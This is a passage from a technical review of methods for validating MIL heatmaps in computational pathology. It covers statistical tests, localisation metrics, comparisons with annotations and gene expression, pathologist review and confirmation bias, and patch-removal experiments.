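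For example, let $d = 2$ and $T = 2.5$, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.044. If the patch would have exceeded the attention threshold only at distances of 2 or more, the corrected p-value is 0.044/0.135 = 0.32, which is no longer significant. If instead a different partner would have replaced the current one at distances above 2.6, the corrected p-value is 0.010, which is stronger evidence than the ordinary p-value.

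In simulations at a 5% significance level, the ordinary test usually gave far fewer than 5% false positives, because the choice of partner had the larger effect. It gave far more than 5% when the researchers selected only patches above the 99.99th percentile of normal attention. The corrected test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% throughout.

On CAMELYON16, Hashimoto and colleagues tested an AttnMIL model on 30 normal slides and 9 with large metastases. The table shows the share of high-attention patches that differed significantly from their partners:

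| Test | Normal slides (297 patches) | Tumour slides (1,962 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective inference | 3.7% | 57.0% |
| Simpler version that uses only part of $Z$ | 3.7% | 46.8% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0% | 11.7% |

The Bonferroni correction misses most differences because it multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible choices, here over 1,000. Even with selective inference, 43% of the high-attention patches on tumour slides did not differ significantly from similar normal tissue. Some of these patches may be tumour that the test failed to detect, but high attention alone was weak evidence of tumour.

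The p-values depend heavily on $\sigma$, which the theory treats as known. The researchers estimated it from 11 slides and do not claim that the p-values are exact when $\sigma$ is estimated. With their 192 numbers per patch, underestimating $\sigma$ by a tenth would raise the false positive rate of the ordinary test from 5% to about 68%. The 3.7% false positive rate on normal slides suggests that the estimate was adequate here, but all the slides came from one hospital. A laboratory with slides from several hospitals should first check the false positive rate on its own normal slides.

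The model is also unusual because it limits each raw attention score to between 0 and 1 before taking the exponential, so no patch can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The method has not yet been extended to TransMIL or MambaMIL.

A significant result means only that the patch differs from one normal patch, not that the prediction depends on it. For mutations and survival, there is no obvious normal tissue to compare with. If the claim is about a whole set of slides, an alternative is to train models on shuffled labels. For example, one could train 19 such models and count the lymphocytes in each model's top patches. If the model trained on the real labels has a higher count than all 19, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

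### A stable artefact

Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, of which 100 show tumour and another 100 have a staining artefact. One method marks the 100 artefact patches after every training run. Another marks 80 tumour patches and 20 others, chosen at random each time. Comparing two runs of each method gives these results on average:

| Method marks | $S$ | $S_+$ | Marked patches that are tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
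| The artefact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mostly tumour | 0.93 | 0.48 | 80% |

The method that never finds tumour is perfectly stable. Cheplygina and colleagues point out that a classifier that calls every instance positive would also be perfectly stable, even though its bag AUC would be 0.5.

A heatmap that marks the artefact could also pass the other checks. If the artefact is more common on positive slides, the model may have learned to rely on it, and the heatmap would then change when the weights are random or the labels shuffled. The stained patches also differ from normal reference tissue, so they would probably be significant under selective inference. Someone has to examine the marked tissue or compare it with an independent measurement to discover the mistake.

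## Comparing heatmaps with annotations and molecular measurements

Comparing heatmaps with pathologists' outlines or molecular measurements tests their localisation accuracy. Training a model on these annotations and measurements would take many slides, but checking heatmaps on a handful can reveal serious errors. Those slides must stay out of training, and their patch labels are only for scoring the heatmaps.

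### The tumour outlines of CAMELYON16

Most comparisons of heatmaps with annotations use CAMELYON16, whose lymph node slides come from two Dutch hospitals and include outlines of the metastases. In *No negatives needed*, D'Amato, van der Laak and Ciompi (2025) calculated that tumour covers between 0.003% and 71% of the tissue on the 160 positive slides. The median is 0.4%, or about 40 patches on a slide with 10,000, and 91 of the slides have less than 1%.

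Tumour outlines have to be converted to patch labels, and there is no standard rule for doing so. D'Amato and colleagues label a patch as tumour if more than half of it lies inside an outline. On a slide with 0.003% tumour, this rule may leave no positive patches. Another rule labels any patch that contains tumour cells as tumour, which keeps the smallest metastases but also includes patches that are almost entirely normal. Two studies that use different rules can therefore report different results for the same heatmap.

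### Measures of agreement

Four measures are common:

- *AUROC* is another name for AUC, calculated here from the scores of tumour and normal patches.
- *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, is about equal to the share of tumour patches for a random heatmap.
- *Dice* measures the overlap between the marked patches and the tumour patches, so it requires a cutoff. With $TP$ tumour patches marked, $FP$ normal patches marked and $FN$ tumour patches missed, it is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$. For patches, this is the same as the F1 score.
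- *FROC* measures the detection of tumours at a fixed number of false alarms. Its usual summary averages the sensitivity at 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false positives per slide.

FROC usually counts whole metastases, so a small one counts as much as a large one, and one correct point inside a metastasis is enough to detect it. FROC suits a tool that directs a pathologist to suspicious places, but it is a poor measure of whether the heatmap covers the whole tumour. *SC-MIL* (2023) used FROC on CAMELYON16 with an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. A common variant of AttnMIL missed most tumour patches, and adding a module that encodes patches with a shared dictionary raised the FROC score by 53.7%.

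AUROC can make a poor heatmap look good when tumour is rare. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches, of which 100 are tumour, and two heatmaps rank them as follows:

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC | Best Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 normal patches first, then all the tumour, then the rest | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 95 tumour patches first, the other 5 last | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the first heatmap, every tumour patch scores higher than 95% of the normal patches. But the other 5%, or 495 patches, score higher than every tumour patch and outnumber them nearly five to one. A pathologist who looked at the 100 highest-scoring patches would see no tumour.

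AUPRC shows the difference, but it also depends on how much tumour there is. If half the slide were tumour and every tumour patch still outranked 95% of the normal ones, the AUPRC would be 0.85 instead of 0.09. AUPRC is therefore a fair way to compare two heatmaps on the same slides, but not across datasets with different amounts of tumour.

Dice and F1 also require a cutoff, and one that works on one slide may fail on the next. The average attention weight is ten times higher on a slide with 1,000 patches than on one with 10,000, so a single cutoff would mark a far larger share of the smaller slide.

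### Additive and attention heatmaps against outlines

Javed and colleagues had a pathologist outline all the cancer on the CAMELYON16 test slides. They then trained an additive model and made one heatmap from its attention scores and another from its patch contributions. Because both heatmaps came from the same model, any difference between them could not be due to one model being better.

The contribution heatmap had an AUPRC of 0.42 and the attention heatmap had 0.36. At the best cutoff for each, the F1 scores were 0.47 and 0.43. The attention heatmap had more false positives in normal tissue. These differences are modest, and without error bars it's hard to say whether another training run would give the same order. Neither heatmap was good enough to outline a tumour.

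A later comparison is less favourable to additive MIL. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SMMILe enables accurate spatial quantification in digital pathology using multiple-instance learning*, tested ten models on eight annotated datasets. They used attention scores for AttnMIL, TransMIL and three similar models, and patch contributions for additive MIL. With Conch, an encoder trained on pathology images, all the models except TransMIL and additive MIL marked little normal tissue on CAMELYON16. Here each heatmap came from a different model, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it shows that choosing an additive model doesn't guarantee better localisation.

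*Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues, 2024) also compared attention with additive MIL, but without outlines. On frozen slides of lung cancer, AttnMIL detected tumour with an AUC of 0.97. Two additive models that differed only in their attention layer each reached 0.96. In the example shown, AttnMIL's attention fell mostly on the edges of the tissue. The first additive model counted most patches as evidence for tumour, while the second counted only a small part of the slide.

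The researchers suspect that the attention at the edges may reflect a bias towards patches containing background. They had no ground truth and left evaluation by pathologists to future work. The three models were almost equally accurate, so the researchers could not use slide labels to tell which heatmap was closest to the tumour. Tumour outlines on even ten of the slides would have helped them compare the heatmaps.

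### SMMILe and the problem of missed tumour

Gao and colleagues also introduced a model, SMMILe, to find tumour that other models miss. During training, it drops some of the highest-scoring patches so that it can't rely on the most obvious tumour alone. It also groups similar neighbouring patches and samples one from each group so that no region dominates. A refinement network then learns from the model's own confident predictions, with a constraint that favours similar labels for neighbouring patches.

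With a general-purpose image encoder, SMMILe's patch-level AUROC on CAMELYON16 was only about 1 percentage point higher than the next best model's (DSMIL), but its F1 score was 23.6 points higher. Gao and colleagues explain that a model may rank patches well within each slide but still require a different cutoff for every slide. They conclude that AUROC alone is not enough to judge localisation.

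With Conch, this lead on CAMELYON16 disappeared, and AttnMIL, CLAM and DSMIL located tumour about as well as SMMILe. The weak heatmaps in some older studies may therefore be partly due to their encoders. On most of the other datasets, SMMILe still led the next four models by 5 to 20 F1 points. The better encoder raised the other models' precision to about SMMILe's level, but they still missed more tumour. CLAM's recall was 5 to 15 points lower than SMMILe's.

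These results are good evidence that a model trained with slide labels can produce accurate tumour maps. They are weaker evidence that the maps explain the slide prediction, because SMMILe's maps come from the refinement network, while its slide prediction comes from other parts of the model. A map could match the outlines closely without showing what the slide prediction depended on.

To check the outlines, the researchers also had a pathologist review every patch on one lung slide and one stomach slide where SMMILe agreed with the annotation and three other models did not. Only 2 of 42 labels on the lung slide and 2 of 37 on the stomach slide were ambiguous. This is reassuring about those patches, but the review left out every patch where SMMILe disagreed with the annotation, and those patches probably contain most of any tumour the annotators missed.

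### When attention has no reason to mark tumour

D'Amato and colleagues trained models to predict what percentage of the tissue is tumour. Their version of AttnMIL makes a prediction for each patch and averages the predictions using the attention weights. In this design, a patch's prediction is also its Single score. The table shows the patch-level AUROC of both heatmaps:

| Dataset | Source of the reference | Attention | Patch predictions |
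|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | Manual outlines | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Breast cancer | Segmentation software | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Colon, surgical specimens | Segmentation software | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Colon, biopsies | Segmentation software | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Skin | Segmentation software | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On some slides, the attention heatmap scored normal tissue higher than tumour, although the patch predictions for the same slides were correct.

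The task may be the reason. If a model gives every tumour patch a 1 and every normal patch a 0, the plain average of these predictions is exactly the tumour percentage. The best attention weights are then all equal, and a heatmap of equal weights has an AUROC of 0.5.

A second experiment fits this explanation. To make small tumours easier to learn, the researchers trained models on the fifth root of the tumour share, which turns 1% into 0.40. If patch predictions are 0 and 1, tumour patches that make up 1% of the slide must then receive 40% of the attention. On CAMELYON16, the AUROC of attention rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

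Only the CAMELYON16 reference was drawn by hand. Software produced the breast and colon references. Its outlines overlap well with manual ones, with Dice scores of about 0.9, but they still contain errors, and a heatmap loses points wherever it correctly disagrees with them.

### Gene expression measured across the tissue

Tumour outlines don't show where a gene is active. *Spatial transcriptomics* measures gene expression at many known positions in a tissue section. In the study behind the 2026 benchmark, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used such measurements to test heatmaps from a model that had learned only from summed expression.

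They took four breast cancer slides from four patients in a public collection, HEST-1k, which matches the measurements to the patches of the same tissue. The experiment had five steps:

1. Choose two genes, FASN and ERBB2, from the 50 whose expression varied most. Each had to be active in at least 10% of the measured spots, and it had to be feasible to train a good model for it.
2. Cut each slide into regions of up to 10 × 10 patches. Each region is a bag, and its label is the gene's total expression over all its patches.
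3. Train a TransMIL model with the Virchow2 encoder on the regions of three slides, and repeat this so that each slide is held out once.
4. Compute LRP, IG, Single and attention heatmaps for the regions of the held-out slide, and reassemble them into a map of the whole slide.
5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the patch scores and the measured expression.

The models predicted the regional totals well, with average correlations of 0.80 for FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. The table shows how closely the heatmaps matched the measurements within the slides:

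| Gene | Slides | Correlation for LRP, IG and Single |
|---|---|---|
| FASN | Three | 0.54 to 0.78 |
| FASN | One | Moderate for IG and Single, but not for LRP |
| ERBB2 | Two | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| ERBB2 | One | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| ERBB2 | One | 0.15 to 0.16 |

Attention had consistently lower correlations than the other three methods for both genes. The paper plots these correlations but doesn't list their values. On the example FASN slide, the attention heatmap was noisy and missed the areas of high expression, while Single reproduced even fine regional differences. As with tumour percentage, the target is a total to which every patch contributes, which may explain why attention followed expression less closely.

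On the FASN slide where only LRP failed, all the methods explained the same model and were compared with the same measurements, so the difference must come from the explanation methods. LRP failed there even though it was the most faithful method for TransMIL in the benchmark. On the weakest ERBB2 slide, LRP, IG and Single did equally badly, which suggests a problem with the model, the measurements or their alignment.

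### How far four slides can carry the claim

The experiment shows that heatmaps can locate a signal when the model's only training label was the signal's total. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call it a proof of concept, which seems right.

Each slide has many patches, but neighbouring patches resemble each other, and there are only four patients. If two methods were equally good, one would beat the other on all four slides with a probability of 1/8, so even a unanimous result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The two genes don't double the evidence, because they were measured on the same slides. They were also chosen partly because models could predict them, so the results may not hold for a typical gene.

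The task was easier than the usual one in two ways. Each label covered at most 100 patches, whereas a slide label may cover 10,000. The label was also the exact sum of the patch values, but laboratories often measure bulk expression in a different piece of the tumour from the one on the slide.

Some of the correlation may also come from differences between regions rather than accurate localisation within them. If half the variance in a gene's expression lies between regions, a heatmap that gave every patch its region's true average would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, without distinguishing any two patches in the same region. Calculating the correlation within each region as well would separate the two effects.

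A map of the tumour is another useful baseline. If a gene is active mainly in tumour cells, a heatmap that marks all tumour equally will correlate with its expression. One can also compare the FASN heatmap with the measured expression of ERBB2. If the heatmap correlates as well with ERBB2 expression as with FASN expression, it probably shows something the two genes have in common.

### Immunostains

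An *immunostain* colours the cells that contain a particular protein. It costs much less than spatial transcriptomics, so a laboratory could check more slides. Few published studies seem to compare MIL heatmaps with immunostains, and Gao and colleagues mention such a comparison only as possible future work.

*Spatial mapping of immunosuppressive CAF gene signatures in H&E-stained images* uses additive MIL to predict a bulk gene signature linked to fibroblasts that suppress the immune response. These fibroblasts carry the protein LRRC15, so staining for it could show whether the patches that contribute most to the prediction contain them.

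A stain used to check a heatmap has to mark what the heatmap is supposed to show. Pathologists use a stain for the protein p16 to diagnose HPV-related cancer, and it marks tumour cells. But a model may recognise these cancers partly by the lymphocytes around the tumour, so its heatmap could differ from the p16 stain even if the model, the heatmap and the stain were all sound.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

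A mismatch may come from the model, the explanation method, the reference or the alignment between reference and slide. Running a patch-removal test first narrows this down. If the heatmap has a low SRG, the explanation method is the first suspect, and the comparison with the reference can wait. If the SRG is high, the other three causes become more likely, and each has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check |
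|---|---|
| The model relies on other tissue | Remove the annotated tissue and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the model doesn't need that tissue. |
| The reference is incomplete or wrong | Ask a pathologist to re-examine the patches where heatmap and reference disagree, without saying which is which. |
| The reference is misaligned | Shift the heatmap by one or two patches in each direction. If agreement rises clearly for the same shift across the slide, correct the alignment. |

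Alignment matters most for small tumours. If a heatmap is perfect except that it is shifted one patch to the side of the reference, the Dice score is 0.95 for a square tumour of 20 × 20 patches, 0.80 for 5 × 5 and 0.50 for 2 × 2. Immunostains are especially prone to misalignment because laboratories often stain a neighbouring section, which has slightly different tissue and may have stretched or folded.

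A heatmap that marks only part of a tumour may still be faithful to the model, because the model may not use the less obvious tumour patches. The unmarked patches are a problem if the heatmap is meant to measure the tumour's size, but not if it is meant to explain the prediction.

### Choosing and reporting on different slides

Reporting the best of several methods and cutoffs tried on only a few annotated slides will give too optimistic a result. Suppose six methods are equally good, and chance makes each one's Dice score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 from one small set of slides to another. If the errors are independent, the best of the six scores will exceed the true value by about 0.06 on average. For comparison, Javed and colleagues found a gap of 0.04 in F1 between additive and attention heatmaps, with both cutoffs chosen on the same slides used to measure F1.

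The patch-removal test needs no annotations, so one can use it to choose the method on unannotated slides and save the annotated ones for a single final check. Setting the cutoff still requires annotations. With ten annotated slides, one can set the cutoff on nine, score the tenth, and repeat this for each slide. Slides from the same patient should be held out together.

Reporting a result for each slide is also better than pooling all patches. One slide with a large tumour can contain more tumour patches than dozens of slides with small metastases, so it may dominate a pooled score.

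### Why tumour detection says little about mutations or survival

Finding metastases is an easy test for a heatmap method because pathologists can see and outline the tissue that makes the slide positive.

In the study by Afonso and colleagues, the designs that detected lung tumour with an AUC of at least 0.96 reached only 0.51 to 0.71 when trained to predict TP53 mutations in breast cancer. In the mutation heatmaps shown, AttnMIL's attention moved from the edges of the tissue to the inside. One additive model marked a few isolated patches, and the other marked no evidence for a mutation on most slides. With AUCs this low, it is unclear whether there was much for a heatmap to show.

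Tumour outlines aren't enough to test a heatmap for a mutation. A heatmap that marked the whole tumour on every slide, whether or not the gene was mutated, would get a perfect Dice score against the outlines but show nothing about the mutation. A map of the mutated cells would be a better reference, though the mutation may have visible effects elsewhere in the tissue.

When a model predicts survival, no stain or outline shows which tissue shortened a patient's life. Researchers can measure whether the high-risk patches contain more dividing cells or fewer lymphocytes, then test whether those features predict survival in other patients. A positive result would support the link between the feature and survival, but it would not confirm the score of any single patch.

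## Having pathologists judge heatmaps

Researchers most often check heatmaps by showing a few examples to a pathologist. Innani and colleagues describe visual inspection as the field's usual practice and want researchers to add quantitative tests. A pathologist's approval shows only that a heatmap is plausible, and a pathologist would probably have approved the misleading heatmap from the blue-square experiment.

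### What a look at a few slides can detect

In *Machine Learning Models Using General and Tissue-Specific Feature Extractors*, de Alencar, Alves and colleagues (2025) picked two lung cancer slides at random. A thoracic pathologist outlined the tumour without seeing the heatmaps, and the researchers compared the outlines with the heatmaps by eye. The heatmaps closely followed the outlines when the encoder was trained only on lung tissue, and spread slightly beyond them when it was trained on many tissues.

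The pathologist drew the outlines without seeing the heatmaps, so the heatmaps could not influence the outlines. Two slides can be enough to detect a method that fails almost everywhere, but they are too few to support the researchers' suggestion that the first model is more specific and the second more sensitive.

Suppose a method gives a bad heatmap on one slide in five. The heatmaps for two random slides would both look fine 64% of the time, and the heatmaps for four would all look fine 41% of the time. A pathologist would need to check 14 slides to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

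*Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology* (Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps from five models on the same four slides, one slide for each diagnostic category. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the oesophagus that can progress through dysplasia (precancerous growth) to cancer. A pathologist who had helped to diagnose the patients scored the heatmaps. Using the same slides for every model allowed a direct comparison, and some models marked much broader areas than others. However, the researchers chose only slides that the models had classified correctly, so the review could not show what the heatmaps look like when a prediction is wrong.

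A second review in the same study was stronger. It used 35 heatmaps of slides with dysplasia or cancer, chosen regardless of whether the prediction was correct. Three readers, who saw neither the model's name nor its prediction, scored how well each heatmap matched the diagnostically relevant tissue. The average score was 3.5 out of 5. The readers noticed too little attention on dysplasia and too much on necrosis, inflammation and stroma. The review included no random heatmaps for comparison, so it's hard to say whether 3.5 is a good score. The readers also had the pathology reports, so they knew what they were supposed to find.

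Kazemi and colleagues report moderate agreement among three readers, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65 (1 would be perfect). This is the reliability of the readers' average score. The reliability of a single reader's score is 0.65/(3 − 2 × 0.65), or about 0.38, so one reader's score is a weak basis for judging a heatmap.

In a study of survival in liver cancer, *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists independently review attention heatmaps. Neither knew the patients' outcomes or the model's predictions, so this knowledge could not bias their judgements. They assessed whether high attention coincided with features such as dense tumour or necrosis, and settled disagreements by discussion. Such a review can establish that the highlighted tissue is recognisable.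 But the pathologists gave no scores, so we can't tell how closely the heatmaps matched these features.

The example patches in the liver study also show that a pathologist can confirm what a high-attention patch contains, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. High-attention patches from a patient who died contained immune cells and reactive stroma, while those from a survivor contained dividing cells and necrosis. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since dividing cells and necrosis usually suggest an aggressive tumour. Attention has no sign, so the survivor's dividing cells may have raised the predicted risk but been outweighed by other tissue.

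### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes and to look harder for flaws in evidence that doesn't. A pathologist who knows that a slide contains cancer may see that the heatmap highlights the tumour and not check the rest of it. If the heatmap highlights stroma or lymphocytes, the pathologist can explain this as a reaction to the tumour. Experts know so many links between tissue and disease that they can find a reason for almost any heatmap.

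*Decoding pathology*, a review of computational pathology, warns that pathologists' expectations can bias how they judge heatmaps. It adds that heatmaps are hard to judge when the model predicts something with no known typical appearance, such as certain mutations.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, measured confirmation bias in 28 pathologists. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate, and did half the evaluations under time pressure. They were more inclined to follow the AI when its wrong estimate matched their own mistake. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect. The AI gave numbers, so the size of the effect may differ for heatmaps, but a heatmap that supports a mistaken diagnosis could reinforce it in the same way.

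Other user studies mainly examine how people respond to explanations. Evans and Retzlaff (2022) describe *The Explainability Paradox* as the first mixed-methods study of how users interact with explanations in digital pathology. They identify dilemmas for developers and propose principles for safer design. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a 2025 study of prostate cancer grading, notes that researchers have rarely tested image explanations with experts. It also cites earlier work in which pathologists preferred visual explanations because they mirror how pathologists think. Pathologists might also scrutinize an explanation less if it feels familiar, so measuring acceptance is a poor substitute for measuring diagnostic accuracy.

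Studies that measure whether MIL heatmaps improve diagnoses are hard to find. Such a study could have pathologists diagnose slides with the model's prediction alone, with a faithful heatmap added, and with a random heatmap added. It should include slides that the model gets wrong, because a convincing heatmap can do the most harm on those.

### Blinded readers and comparison patches

Zheng, Jian and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Lymph Node Metastasis Status from Primary Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer Histology Slides*, came closer to a controlled test. Their attention-based model predicts from the bladder tumour whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. They described high-attention (red) areas of the heatmap as positive evidence and low-attention (blue) areas as negative evidence. Calling the blue areas negative evidence is a mistake, because a low attention weight means the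 model made little use of a patch, not that the patch counted against the prediction.

They reviewed the patches more carefully. They chose 50 slides from patients whose cancer had spread and 50 from patients whose cancer had not, and took the 15 highest-scoring patches from each slide. One pathologist examined all 1,500 patches without knowing which group they came from.

| Main tissue in the patch | Cancer had spread (750 patches) | Cancer had not spread (750 patches) |
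|---|---|---|
| Stroma | 336 | 16 |
| Stroma with lymphocytic inflammation (included above) | 241 | 0 |
| Tumour | 45 | 654 |

This is much better evidence than a few heatmaps, because the pathologist recorded named features and could not adjust them to match the slide label. The significance test treats the patches as independent, although patches from the same slide tend to be alike. If the correlation within slides were 0.5, the 750 patches in each group would carry about as much information as 94 independent ones. The differences would probably still be significant, because they are so large.

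The review included no low-scoring or random patches, so it can't show whether the model selected inflamed stroma more often than chance would. If 45% of all patches on the slides with spread were stroma, a random choice would have given the same result, but if only 15% were, the model gave stroma extra attention. Either way, testing whether the prediction depends on stroma would require removing it and running the model again.

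A stronger design would have five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of high-scoring, low-scoring and random patches from each slide. For methods with signed scores, take strongly negative patches and patches near zero as separate groups.
2. Mix the patches from all slides and hide the scores, slide labels and predictions.
3. Before the review, fix a list of features to record, such as lymphocytes, necrosis and dividing cells, with an option for "none of these".
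4. Have at least three readers record the features independently, and show some patches twice to check whether each reader is consistent.
5. Report the readers' agreement on each feature before any discussion, and compare the groups of patches slide by slide.

For rare features, the percentage of patches on which readers agree can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

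Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two readers each mark necrosis on 10% of the patches, they would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of all patches. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

### Counting cells instead of looking

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call visual inspection laborious and prone to confirmation bias. In the HPV analysis mentioned at the start, they counted cells instead. Their TransMIL model had an AUC of 0.90, and 42 of the 412 slides in the dataset were HPV-positive.

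For each positive slide, the researchers took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores. Software divided the slide into tumour, border and non-tumour tissue and assigned each cell to one of five types. The researchers then calculated what share of the cells in the top patches belonged to each combination of cell type and region. A clustering algorithm used these shares to sort the slides into four groups, leaving one slide on its own.

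| Group | Cells in the top patches | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 44% immune cells inside the tumour | A known sign of HPV, which a pathologist confirmed |
| G2 | Many immune cells outside the tumour, with every slide from the tonsil | A shortcut based on where HPV-related tumours often arise |
| G3 | 74% tumour cells and 11% immune cells inside the tumour | An unrecognised sign of HPV, or a confounder |
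| G4 | No pronounced pattern in the three main cell measures | Unknown |

Healthy tonsils are full of immune cells, so the counts in G2 could reflect either a response to the virus or normal tonsil tissue. One could check whether the model gives more false positives for HPV-negative tumours from the tonsil than for those from elsewhere, or remove the non-tumour tissue from the G2 slides and see whether the predictions change.

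In group G3, a pathologist examined five whole slides and found none of the usual signs of HPV. The tumours had few or no lymphocytes and showed keratinisation (the production of keratin, a protein found in skin), which made them look HPV-negative. The model still classified many of the slides in this group correctly. It may have used a sign that pathologists don't recognise, but this remains a hypothesis, because cell counts don't rule out other cues, such as staining, and the pathologist examined only five slides.

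Like the bladder study, this one did not compare the top patches with others from the same slides. If tumour cells make up 74% of the cells on a whole slide, finding 74% in the top patches does not show that the model ranks tumour-rich patches higher. Counting cells in a random tenth of the patches would provide a baseline without extra work from a pathologist.

### Trying to refute an explanation

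Once a reviewer has put an explanation into words, such as "lymphocytes lower the predicted risk", one can look for cases that contradict it. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues did this in *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) for a MIL model that predicts risk in colorectal cancer. They define an explanation as a plain-language description that predicts the model's output.

They moved a patch-sized window across the tissue in overlapping steps, so that a feature gradually came into view, and recorded the model's risk logit at three positions. They tested three parts of an explanation based on earlier analyses of the model:

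| Feature entering the window | Expected effect on risk | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Lower | Higher, and glands often scored very high elsewhere |
| Lymphocytes | Lower | Higher here, though many other regions with lymphocytes scored low |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Higher | Higher, with the logit rising from 6 to 11, and highly consistent |

One counterexample refutes the claim that lymphocytes always lower the risk, but it can't show how often the claim fails. The test is also confounded, because tissue leaves one side of the window as the feature enters the other. Like Single, the test scores each patch alone, so it doesn't account for how much attention the patch receives on the whole slide.

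Schirris and colleagues also compared whole explanations. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, described 132 hand-picked patches in words. It then used each description and a proposed explanation to guess whether the risk model's score was high or low. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation gave an AUC of 0.79. A much simpler one, that tumour cells raise the risk and lymphocytes lower it, gave 0.77. Reversing the simple explanation gave 0.11, and a nonsense explanation about cows and camels gave 0.60. The test therefore separated good explanations from bad ones, but the extra detail added almost no benefit. Newer AI models might describe the tissue well enough for the detail to help.

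HIPPO, the method that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used in the blue-square experiment, works on the whole slide. It removes chosen patches from a bag, or adds patches from another slide, and runs the model again. Users can choose the patches from a pathologist's annotation or an attention heatmap, or let a search algorithm find those with the largest effect.

In one case, a model using the CTransPath encoder missed a metastasis and its attention was highest on fat, suggesting that the fat had caused the error. After a pathologist checked the outline of the fat and the researchers removed it, the model predicted metastasis correctly, so the fat did explain the error. Adding the same fat to the other 48 positive slides rarely caused errors. In tests of models with five different encoders, it turned between one and five correct predictions per model into misses.

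The removal test does not show how the fat caused the error. The fat patches may have counted as evidence against cancer, or they may only have taken attention away from the tumour, and removing them would correct the prediction in either case. In an AttnMIL model with a linear head, the sign of the fat patches' contributions would show whether they counted against cancer.

HIPPO can also test whether tissue near a tumour is enough for a positive prediction. The researchers took a ring of tissue 1,024 micrometres wide from around each of 49 metastases and added each ring to 80 normal slides. Averaged over those slides, the model using the UNI encoder predicted cancer for the rings from 10 metastases, and the model using the Phikon encoder did so for 5. The UNI model classified another slide correctly, but the tumour alone was not enough for it to predict cancer. A pathologist who saw that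 tumour in red on a heatmap would have had no reason to suspect this.

HIPPO requires a model that ignores the order of the patches, so it suits AttnMIL better than the original TransMIL or MambaMIL. *SCALE* points out that methods like HIPPO, which move tissue without changing it, can't generate altered tissue. HIPPO can show that a tumour patch matters, but not whether the model responded to the size, colour or spacing of the nuclei. To test a claim about nuclear size, one would have to edit the image so that only the size changes, then rerun the encoder and the MIL model.
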